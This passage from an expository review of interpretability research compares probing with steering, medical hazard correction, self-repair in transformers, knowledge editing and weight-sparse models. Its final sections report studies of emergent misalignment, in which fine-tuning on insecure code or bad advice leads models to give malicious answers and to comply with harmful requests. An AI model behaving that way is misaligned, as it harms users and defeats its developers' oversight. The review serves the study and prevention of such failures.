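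In general, if Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ describes the variation within each class, the best linear probe under standard assumptions points along Σ⁻¹Δμ. Steering methods often use Δμ itself. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between these two by calculating

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

for a range of values of λ. A small λ gives a direction close to the probe's, and a very large one gives a direction close to Δμ. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion weights and two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment. To make the comparison fair, they chose the strength of each push so that all directions changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

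Sadeghi and Becker measured reading by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). The best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ scored only 0.60 to 0.89. But for steering towards true answers, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two was 27 to 56 percent better on new data. That gain shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for reading and steering.

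A probe can therefore fail as a steering vector because it reads something that hardly affects the output, or because it reads something important along an unsuitable direction. Using the difference between average activations instead fixes only the second problem. Both problems may help explain why linear probes steered so badly in AxBench.

### Missed hazards in patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether several methods could use accurate readings of a model's internal state to correct its medical advice. They used 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians judged to contain a hazard, such as anaphylaxis or a dangerous drug interaction. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B to act as a triage assistant, and counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". The model detected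 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45 percent. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards with four methods. Three of them used Qwen:

- They trained an SAE on layer 14 and fixed the 20 features most strongly associated with hazards at their average level in detected cases.
- In what they call activation patching, they subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, and added the result at layer 22.
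- In truthfulness separator vector steering, they did the same at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate.

The fourth method used Steerling-8B, whose calculations pass through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. Users can set the strength of each concept directly. The model detected 51 of the 144 hazards before any correction, and the researchers tried to correct it on the physician-written cases. The table gives the best main setting for each method, along with two random controls.

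| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 (Qwen) | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

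The best method raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 but failed to correct 60 of the original 79 misses. Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between the information in the model's activations and its output, and conclude that current methods of changing activations cannot reliably close it.

### How much of the gap is real

The 53-point difference comes from subtracting the share of hazards detected, 45.1 percent, from an AUROC of 98.2 percent. The share detected depends on how readily the model raises an alarm, whereas AUROC measures only how well a score ranks hazards above harmless cases. Even with a perfect AUROC of 1, most hazards could be missed if the alarm threshold were too high. Accuracy is a fairer basis for comparison, with the probe classifying about 96 percent of cases correctly and the model answering correctly in 281 of 400 cases, or 70 percent.

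Much of the remaining difference comes from the list of phrases. Qwen often recommended action in words that weren't on the list, for instance by telling staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list, its detection rate rose from 45 to 73 percent, so it missed 39 hazards instead of 79. Basu and colleagues argue that the original list affected steered and unsteered answers equally and so did not bias the steering results. But they built the steering vector from the difference between answers that contained a listed phrase and answers that did not, so the vector may partly have captured wording. Some of the 19 corrections may therefore be changes in wording.

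The probe's task was also easier than it seems, because a probe could use differences in style between the two sources of cases. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, of which 132 were hazardous. The other 200 were real messages from patients, of which 12 were hazardous. Labeling every physician-written case hazardous and every real message harmless would catch 132 of the 144 hazards and raise 68 false alarms in 256 harmless cases. This rule ignores medical content, yet it has an AUROC of about 0.83 and is right 80 percent of the time.

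The probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the model's first layer. Its input was the average activation over all the tokens in the prompt, which at that depth contained little information beyond which words appeared. This shows that someone with several hundred labelled cases can predict the physicians' judgments from the text. It is much weaker evidence that the model had reached those judgments and failed to act on them.

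The steering experiments have weaknesses too. None of them pushed along the direction of the accurate probe. The cosine between the separator vector and the direction that distinguishes hazardous from harmless cases was only 0.50. Activation patching and the separator vector were the same operation at neighbouring layers, so their similar results count as roughly one finding. The best result came at the highest strength the researchers tried, where they had no random control. They also did not report how often steering caused false alarms in harmless cases, which matters because a model that told every patient to call 911 would correct all the misses and disrupt none of the detections.

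The SAE result is the hardest to interpret. Basu and colleagues trained the SAE on activations from only 62,662 tokens, far fewer than researchers normally use. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at each token, so it hardly reduced an activation to a few features. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and changing 20 of those may have made little difference. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

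Yet replacing activations with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few answers, and here nothing changed in any condition, so the edit may not have taken effect. Programming errors of this kind do occur. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) had to avoid a common way of loading models because it made their code for reading activations fail without warning.

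Steerling-8B is a poor test of the gap between reading and control, because its concepts carried little information about the hazards. Their average strength was 0.053 when a hazard was detected and 0.051 when it was missed. Switching the hazard concepts off also worked better than any other setting, which suggests that the corrections came from general disruption.

Qwen still missed more than a quarter of the hazards under the better list, and a vector calculated from its activations corrected only a minority of the misses under the original list. At strength 5 the vector gained 10 cases overall while a random direction lost 6, so the vector did carry some useful information. The study gives good reason not to assume that an accurate probe will lead to a reliable correction, but it does not show that the model contained near-perfect medical knowledge that no intervention could use.

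### Steering towards true answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had much more success with a similar idea in *Inference-Time Intervention*, which used the 817 questions of a test called TruthfulQA. They selected the attention heads whose probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. In LLaMA-7B they selected 48 heads, and the best probe was right on 83.3 percent of new examples. At every token the model generated, they added ασθ to each selected head's output, where θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α was usually 15. Wang and Veitch later repeated this experiment before they tried editing random heads.

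The main score was the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, since a model can avoid every falsehood by answering "I have no comment". For Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of LLaMA-7B, the score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The vectors also helped on tests they had not been made for. LLaMA-7B improved from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

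Reading clearly contributed to the correction, but mainly by identifying which heads to change. When Li and colleagues shifted activations along the probes' own directions, LLaMA-7B's score rose only from 30.5 to 34.8 percent, compared with 42.3 percent when they used the difference between averages. Wang and Veitch's success with random heads suggests that even the choice of heads may have mattered less than it seemed. Putting examples of good answers in the prompt also worked better than the intervention. When each method could use 5 percent of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 49.5 percent with prompting, 43.5 percent with the intervention, and 51.4 percent with both.

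The method has not transferred well to some newer models. According to *REAL* (2025), it lowered the multiple-choice accuracy of two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA from about 40 percent to 24 and 31 percent, though it helped several Llama models. Basu and colleagues also used a Qwen model, so some of their difficulty may come from the model. *REAL* uses a different way of reading the activations to choose where to intervene, and its scores are higher.

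Other successors use the reading to adjust the intervention while the model is running. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that Li and colleagues applied the same strength to every answer, which can spoil answers that were already correct. Its method uses a probe to decide whether to intervene and how strongly, though the probe does not have to produce the correction itself. The method reaches 80.6 percent on the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness.

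Skifstad and colleagues also adjust the strength continuously. At each layer they measure how far the activation z is from a target along a direction v, the difference between two averages. They then add

u = (β* − v·z)Kv,

where β* is the target and v·z the current reading. The matrix K is what separates this from ordinary steering. They calculate it from the derivatives of the model's layers, so that it takes account of how the following layers will transform the push, and it can turn the push away from v. In the example with h₁ and h₂, a calculation of this kind would reveal that h₂ has ten times as much effect on the score.

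Skifstad and colleagues combine a reading of the model's internal state with information about how changes in that state affect later computation. The computer gets this information by calculating derivatives, so nobody has to understand why the layers respond as they do. They report that their method outperformed earlier steering methods at making models more truthful and less toxic, among other tasks.

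### Input features and output features

Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Like a probe's direction, an SAE feature can accurately indicate an internal state and still have little effect on the output.

Arad and colleagues distinguish *input features*, which mainly respond to the input, from *output features*, which mainly drive the output. They filtered features for AxBench by output score, which is based on the 20 tokens that a feature should make most likely. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among those 20.

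The feature for "primary" that failed to steer had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The feature that made the model write fluently about hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern was reversed in the last third. Features in between often scored low on both. A few scored high on both but were not especially good for steering. One that responded to "contact" made the model write "lenses", as though "contact" had been the previous word.

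This pattern makes sense if early features supply information for later calculations. A feature that registers the word "Kazakhstan" helps the model look up facts about the country, but strengthening it would not necessarily favor "Astana" over "Nur-Sultan". The output score measures only the effect on the next token after one neutral opening, so it is a rough guide to such features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that the effect of steering varies between prompts and can even be the opposite of what was intended. It proposes studying how a change to a feature travels through the rest of the model.

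The same direction in a model's internal state can be used both to detect an unwanted output and to correct it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B for data in JSON, which the model always wrapped in extra formatting marks. They subtracted the final matrix's row for the first of these marks from its row for an opening brace. The difference gave a direction that distinguished wrapped answers from clean ones, and adding it removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions had this effect. The choice here is between two possible next tokens, so the direction that controls the output is also good for detecting which one the model will produce.

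The same model often invents answers to questions about places that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but adding the difference between the average activations for the two groups made the model invent more answers. Galeone and colleagues then took a direction that detects uncertainty and rotated it by 15 degrees towards one that favours words of refusal. Refusals rose from 13 to 60 percent on 30 questions with subtle inventions, and the model wrongly refused 1 of 55 real questions.

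The paper presents the turn as a partial bridge between detection and control, but its harder test compared the combined direction only with no steering. In a smaller test, the model refused 18 of 20 invented questions with the turn and 17 without it, so the turn may have contributed little. The paper also reports that the angle between two directions does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

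Effective steering does not require readability either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports cases in which a vector makes a model perform a task although even a nonlinear probe cannot read the task's answer from the activations. When the task was to give an object's colour, a probe appeared to succeed, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82 to 88 percent of the time. But a second probe, trained on shuffled answers, did as well or better, so the first may only have learned which answers were common.

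Choosing features by their effects has led to successful corrections in a vision model. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning practitioners a tool that ranks SAE features by their estimated contribution to the prediction, calculated as each feature's activation multiplied by the derivative of the prediction with respect to it. In one task, the model misclassified images because of text written over them, and in the other, it assigned women to lower-status jobs. All eight participants corrected both failures, mostly by suppressing features, sometimes without having identified the cause.

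The participants already knew the right label for each image, and they corrected the model's output on a few images rather than its general behaviour. Several worried about side effects. The study also cites an earlier estimate that only 10 to 15 percent of features in this kind of model can be steered meaningfully.

### Detecting an error without knowing the right answer

Correcting the output is also harder when a question has many possible answers. When a probe detects that a model has missed a hazard, the output should have been an alarm, because that was the only alternative. But a probe that detects a false statement about Kazakhstan's capital does not identify the correct city, and the direction it supplies may contain no information about Astana.

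Roy and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers to 500 trivia questions by shifting the activations of seven models along a direction associated with errors. They tried six strengths in each model, and none corrected a single answer. Their probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and they intervened at only one layer and one token, so a better intervention might have corrected some answers. But even an excellent error detector would not have supplied the correct answers.

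Sadeghi and Becker found that such a signal can make a model decline to answer. They gave three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and sampled several answers to each question. They then steered the models towards not knowing. Among wrong answers that a model rarely repeated, the share that turned into "I don't know" or something similar rose by 18 to 44 percentage points. Among wrong answers that it gave consistently, the share rose by only 2 to 5 points. Steering corrected few errors, even when the right answer had appeared among the samples, and steering in a random direction corrected about as many.

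A model's full activations sometimes contain information that a single direction lacks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports two ways of trying to change which action an agent would choose. Adding a direction associated with the intended action succeeded in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole state across 12 tokens with the state from a run that favoured the intended action succeeded in 20.8 percent. Replacement can help only when someone already has a run that leads to the right result, so it cannot help when nobody knows the answer.

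An engineer can also use a probe without changing any activations. Basu and colleagues suggest using one as a separate monitor that passes doubtful cases to a person. If the probe flagged an error about Kazakhstan's capital, the program could look up the current name and add it to the prompt. The correction would then come from outside the model, and the probe would only need to detect the error reliably. In Roy and colleagues' five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did, but the probe could flag them before the model had written anything.

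## Whether a network absorbs or spreads a local change

An engineer who edits one part of a network needs the edit to change the intended answer and leave most others alone. The rest of the network may cancel the change or spread it to behaviours the engineer did not mean to alter. Editing one component leaves the equations of the others intact, but later components compute from the altered activations, so their outputs can still change.

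### When later components make up for a loss

Suppose an attention head adds 3 units to the score of the right answer. A researcher removes it, and a later head compensates by adding 2 more units. The score falls by only 1, so the first head looks like a minor part of the mechanism. Interpretability researchers call this compensation self-repair, and they measure it as the difference between the expected drop in the score, here 3, and the actual drop, here 1.

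In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a network absorbs a local change, using a seven-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

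This model showed self-repair even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, since it might train a network to work without those parts. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components by accident and so favour networks that still work when this happens.

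Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text. They found self-repair across several model families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

One cause they identified is purely arithmetical. Before calculating scores, a transformer divides the final stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so everything that remains counts for more. If r is the old length divided by the new one, and nothing else responds, the score changes by

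(r − 1) × (original score) + r × (change in the head's contribution).

If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and r is 1.02, the score changes by 0.3 − 0.51, or −0.21. Rescaling alone therefore makes up for more than half of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

They also found neurons that partly undo what earlier heads contribute. If a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair on one task in GPT-2 small to two attention heads that suppress the answer in a similar way.

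### Backups and counterweights

In the first example, the extra 2 units could come from a backup that starts working when the first head fails, or from a counterweight that was subtracting 2 units all along and stops when it has nothing to oppose. Removing the head gives the same result in both cases, but halving its output would distinguish them. Of the 1.5 units lost, a counterweight that responds in proportion would make up for 1, while a backup that responds only to complete failure would make up for none.

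Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran graded tests of this kind on four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps towards the values they take for a matching statement with the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. The contribution E roughly followed a straight line,

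E = a + γλ,

where λ is 1 when the main neurons have their normal values and −1 when they have the opposite ones. The number a is the component's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is the strength of its link to the main neurons. A negative γ means that the component is a counterweight.

Of the 81 later components examined, 68 had a reliable link, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. Components whose weights were better aligned with the main neurons' output tended to have stronger links, so the weights alone partly indicated which components would respond.

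Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact network. Rushing and Nanda had doubted that it has any single explanation. The straight lines are good evidence for the newer view in this task, where rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases checked. But Ahmad and colleagues tested the four models on only one task, with a one-word answer, and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth.

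In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead describe backups that are dormant until something fails. They used a task in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and GPT-2 small has to name Mary as the recipient. Three heads play a large part in supplying the name. Removing all three changed Mary's lead over John, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

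To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the three main heads in place and then without them. They ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. The ranking distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups belonged to this particular circuit.

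They also proved that measuring each component of the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A correct circuit diagram of the intact network can therefore be a poor guide to the edited one.

The two accounts partly overlap, since Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads on the same task in GPT-2 small and found that seven fitted a straight line, all of them acting as counterweights. The distinction matters for steering because a counterweight would interfere with an attempt to strengthen the first head, while a dormant backup would not. In the example, raising the head's contribution by 3 units would make the counterweight subtract another 2, so the score would rise by only 1. An engineer who knew this could triple the increase to compensate, although Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight line fails for large changes.

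This kind of opposition is common even when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what consecutive layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to oppose part of the previous layer's. The average cosine between the two contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others.

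Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why effective steering has sometimes needed pushes up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. They propose steering along directions that the next layer does not cancel, but they have tested neither the explanation nor the proposal. An engineer could find such directions from the layer's derivatives, much as Skifstad and colleagues' steering method does, without knowing what the directions represent.

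### Edits that leave the old fact in place

An edit can also fail because the network already had a second source of the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing. The researchers changed facts in three language models with several methods, including ROME, which writes a new fact into one MLP block. The edits did well on the usual tests, but in some contexts the models went back to the original answer. With two of the methods, this happened in more than 70 percent of cases in one test. The researchers had selected cases that were prone to this failure, so the figure is not a normal failure rate.

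To find out why the old answer returned, they copied activations from runs where it did into runs where the edit held. In the earlier layers, the new fact built up more weakly at the last token of the subject's name, but the old answer did not overtake it there. The reversal happened in later layers, at the end of the prompt, where certain attention heads supplied information about the original fact.

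In a version of Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, switching off the attention heads that most favoured the old answer cut that answer's average probability from 57 to 36 percent. The new answer's probability rose only from 16 to 21 percent, so these heads were a partial cause. Xie and colleagues found similar heads in a smaller model that had supposedly unlearned some facts.

In the Kazakhstan example, an edit to a middle layer might make "Astana" the top answer to a simple question, while a later head still adds to the score of "Nur-Sultan". The head can do this without responding to the edit. Guo and colleagues got their most robust results by editing the layers that look up a fact, but for some facts an engineer may have to change later heads too. Xie and colleagues suggest changing later heads as a remedy and say the problem remains open.

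### When features share directions

A change can also spread to unrelated features. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a network representing three features in a plane might place them 120 degrees apart. Moving an activation one unit along the first direction would then lower the reading along each of the other two by half a unit.

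The overlap can be much smaller in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. Pushing one unit along a feature would then shift the reading of a typical unrelated feature by about 0.016, and pushing ten units would shift it by about 0.16.

Suppose later neurons respond only to readings of at least 0.1, and the other features all start at zero. The small push would have almost no side effects, while the large one would raise about a quarter of the other features above the threshold. This may be one reason strong steering damages text that weaker steering leaves intact. Real features are not random directions, though, and related ones may overlap much more.

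Superposition makes self-repair a worse problem for an engineer. If later layers cancel most of a small push, the engineer has to use a larger one, which disturbs more features.

### Ripple effects and repeated edits

Some spreading is desirable. A model edited to give Astana as the name of Kazakhstan's capital should also change its answer about where the Kazakh parliament sits. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. A good edit changes the answers that follow from the new fact and leaves the others alone.

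The usual tests, which Xie and colleagues also used, cover the new answer, rewordings and unrelated facts, but not ripple effects. A model could do well on all three and still place the Kazakh parliament in Nur-Sultan. Across three sets of cases in Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit protected unrelated facts better than ROME, scoring 88 to 92 out of 100 against 83 to 85, but it carried the new fact to rewordings less reliably, scoring 84 to 92 against 95 to 99. Fine-tuning scored only 34 to 52 on unrelated facts.

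Whether an edit has the right ripple effects depends on how the model computes the related answers. One edit can correct both the capital and the seat of parliament if the model works out the seat of parliament from its record of the capital, but each fact needs its own edit if training stored them separately. ROME's change acts mainly on the key for Kazakhstan, so it may have little effect on a question that begins with "Astana" and asks which country it is the capital of. An engineer could use an accurate account of the mechanism to work out which related facts to edit, but could also find out by asking the model about them.

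Side effects that are harmless after one edit can build up over many. Xie and colleagues tested several methods, including r-ROME, a revision of ROME that addresses the collapse of models during a series of edits. Milder damage could also accumulate because of superposition, since ROME's edits affect other inputs whose keys overlap with the edited one.

If the overlap is typically 0.01, one edit disturbs an unrelated input by 1 percent of the size of an intended change. Disturbances in random directions partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of the number of edits. It would take 10,000 edits to disturb the input as much as an intended change, or 100 if the disturbances all pointed the same way. AlphaEdit reduces the overlap by confining each edit to directions that barely overlap with the keys of protected facts. Real keys may overlap more or less than this, so an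 engineer who plans thousands of edits has to test the model repeatedly along the way.

### Training networks to be more modular

If ordinary training produces networks whose parts overlap, developers could train them differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections and was less likely to contribute to unrelated behaviours.

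Researchers tested the sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the network was fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model with similar overall performance. Fixing only the circuit at its average activations severely damaged performance on the task.

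The circuit for quotation marks needs nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the place where the quotation should close. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine used for this task. An engineer who wanted to edit them could check the other 32 for side effects. More complex circuits were less isolated, and the main components of one that tracks nested lists had 283 connections.

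The explanation of the list circuit also predicted a mistake. The circuit determines how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

This is stronger evidence than the search that found the circuits. According to *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, circuits found in this way can succeed at a nonsensical task, use components for functions they don't have in the full model, and behave very differently from the model on slightly unfamiliar inputs. The long-list test avoids these problems because it used the whole model. But both ablation tests measured performance only on the circuit's own task, so they don't show how much else an edit to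 the circuit would change.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights across many kinds of text. They removed a weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, had another language model write a short rule describing those places, and tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 percent in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training therefore made individual weights much easier to describe, but most nonzero weights still had no reliable short description.

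Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model can improve both capability and interpretability, but they found it difficult to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

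Researchers also tried using a sparse model to control an existing dense one. They trained the two together, with maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use a single mark where it should have used a double one. A second experiment had a weaker effect. The translated change would have to work better than a steering vector, computed by subtracting one set of average activations from another, to show that the explanation gave them more control.

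### How far the biological comparisons hold

Self-repair resembles genetic compensation, but a network responds exactly the same way each time a researcher repeats a run. This makes it practical to measure the compensating response at several settings and predict its effect at others.

Removing a head from a network affects the output directly, and also indirectly when later components compensate for the loss. The direct effect is usually larger, because this self-repair is mostly incomplete. On tokens where later components overcompensate, the indirect effect is larger, and removing a helpful head improves the answer. Indirect effects in a food web can similarly outweigh a predator's direct effect on its prey.

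Unlike an ecologist, an engineer can test an intervention on copies and undo it exactly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher could remove each one in turn, or test all 10,296 pairs. But the task with Mary and John involves at least 11 heads, and there are about nine quadrillion possible sets of 11, too many to test. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that no one can test an edit on every possible prompt. Gong and colleagues found most of the backups with fewer than 300 measurements because they already knew which three heads to remove first.

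## Whether an explanation helps training change a model lastingly

A steering vector acts at one place in a network, and later layers can cancel much of its effect. Training adjusts the weights of all the layers together until the output changes, so it can also weaken the components that would have counteracted the change. After training, nobody has to add a vector while the model runs. But ordinary fine-tuning has the same advantages, so a fair test of whether an explanation helps is to compare training that uses it with the same training done without it.

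*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) identifies another difference between steering and training. A transformer block adds its output F(x) to the stream vector x. Steering after the block changes the sum, whereas training the block changes only F(x). Each method can therefore make changes that the other can't, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

### Supplying a trait during training

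Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves in general. For example, models trained to write code with hidden security flaws sometimes give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

One way to prevent such changes is to use persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can compute a persona vector automatically from a written description of the trait, as a difference between average activations. In preventative steering, they add the vector for the *unwanted* trait during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards.

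Suppose the training data favour the answers a model would give if its activations were 3 units further along the vector for hallucination, the tendency to present made-up information as fact. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce that shift. If researchers add the 3 units themselves during training, the weights don't need to produce any of it, and the activations return to their old level when the researchers stop. If they add only 2 units, fine-tuning changes the weights to produce the remaining 1.

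*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), by two of the researchers who introduced persona vectors, tested this on new facts. Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each in 20 wordings. They expected this to encourage hallucination, because it trains the model to state things it has no record of. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 percent. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy to 37 percent. Adding the vector during training controlled hallucination equally well and left accuracy at 79 percent, with no loss on MMLU. The vector was more useful during training than afterwards, but the comparison did not include a random vector or a method that works without access to activations.

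Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for side effects that MMLU would miss. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination and added the hallucination vector at increasing strengths. At the highest strength, the models still hallucinated in at least 70 percent of cases, but they complied with far fewer harmful requests. On one test, compliance fell from 72 to 4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61 to 22 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector affected refusals more than hallucination. Some of this improvement may only have undone damage from the training data, which had made the models much more compliant. With the sycophancy vector, compliance in the Llama model instead rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent.

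These are single runs, but they show that a vector named after one trait can change a different trait without much change in MMLU scores or coherence. Chen and Arditi may have controlled hallucination better because they steered at every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered at only one. The training data also differed.

### Steering in the wrong direction

By the same arithmetic, steering *away* from a trait during training should leave the model with more of it. If researchers subtract 3 units, the weights have to supply 6 to fit the data, and all 6 remain when the subtraction stops.

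Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a reversal of this kind when they fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Steering away from a direction associated with misalignment raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24 to 50 percent, while random vectors of the same size did not. The result held for three random seeds. Samyani, in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, trained a model on a mixture of Spanish, French and German answers and found that subtracting the Spanish vector during training produced more Spanish. In another of the experiments, subtracting an "evil" vector did not increase misalignment, so the reversal does not always occur.

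Drake and Eberstadt explain their result differently. They think suppressing the direction works when the harm in the training data is hidden, as in insecure code, but backfires when the harm is obvious. On either explanation, someone who had correctly identified the direction could still have doubled the problem by misjudging how suppressing it would affect training.

Researchers can also use persona vectors before training starts, by projecting training examples onto a vector and flagging those likely to encourage the trait. Drake and Eberstadt used a related measure, based on how much the misalignment direction helps a model fit the data. This measure correctly ranked four datasets by how much misalignment they caused. A random ranking would be correct one time in 24, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

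### Blocking a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction completely while training runs. If v is a vector of length one, each activation h becomes

h − (v·h)v,

so its reading along v is zero whatever the weights supply. Training gains nothing by strengthening that direction and has to fit the data in another way. This may be why removal avoids the reversal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that projecting the direction out reduced misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with the same medical data. They also report that the developers of concept ablation fine-tuning cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a model with 32 billion weights and about sixfold in one with 24 billion.

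Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised features instead of removing them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, which made it misaligned on other subjects, and then searched for the features responsible:

1. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original and listed the SAE features at layer 20 whose activations had changed most.
2. They steered the original model with each feature to see whether it caused misalignment, and steered the fine-tuned model the opposite way to see whether that repaired it.
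3. They ranked the features that passed by how strongly they could change behaviour before the text became incoherent, and kept 20.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is proportional to max(0, z − z₀)², where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. If z₀ is 2, the squared term is 9 when z rises to 5 and 0 when z falls to 1.

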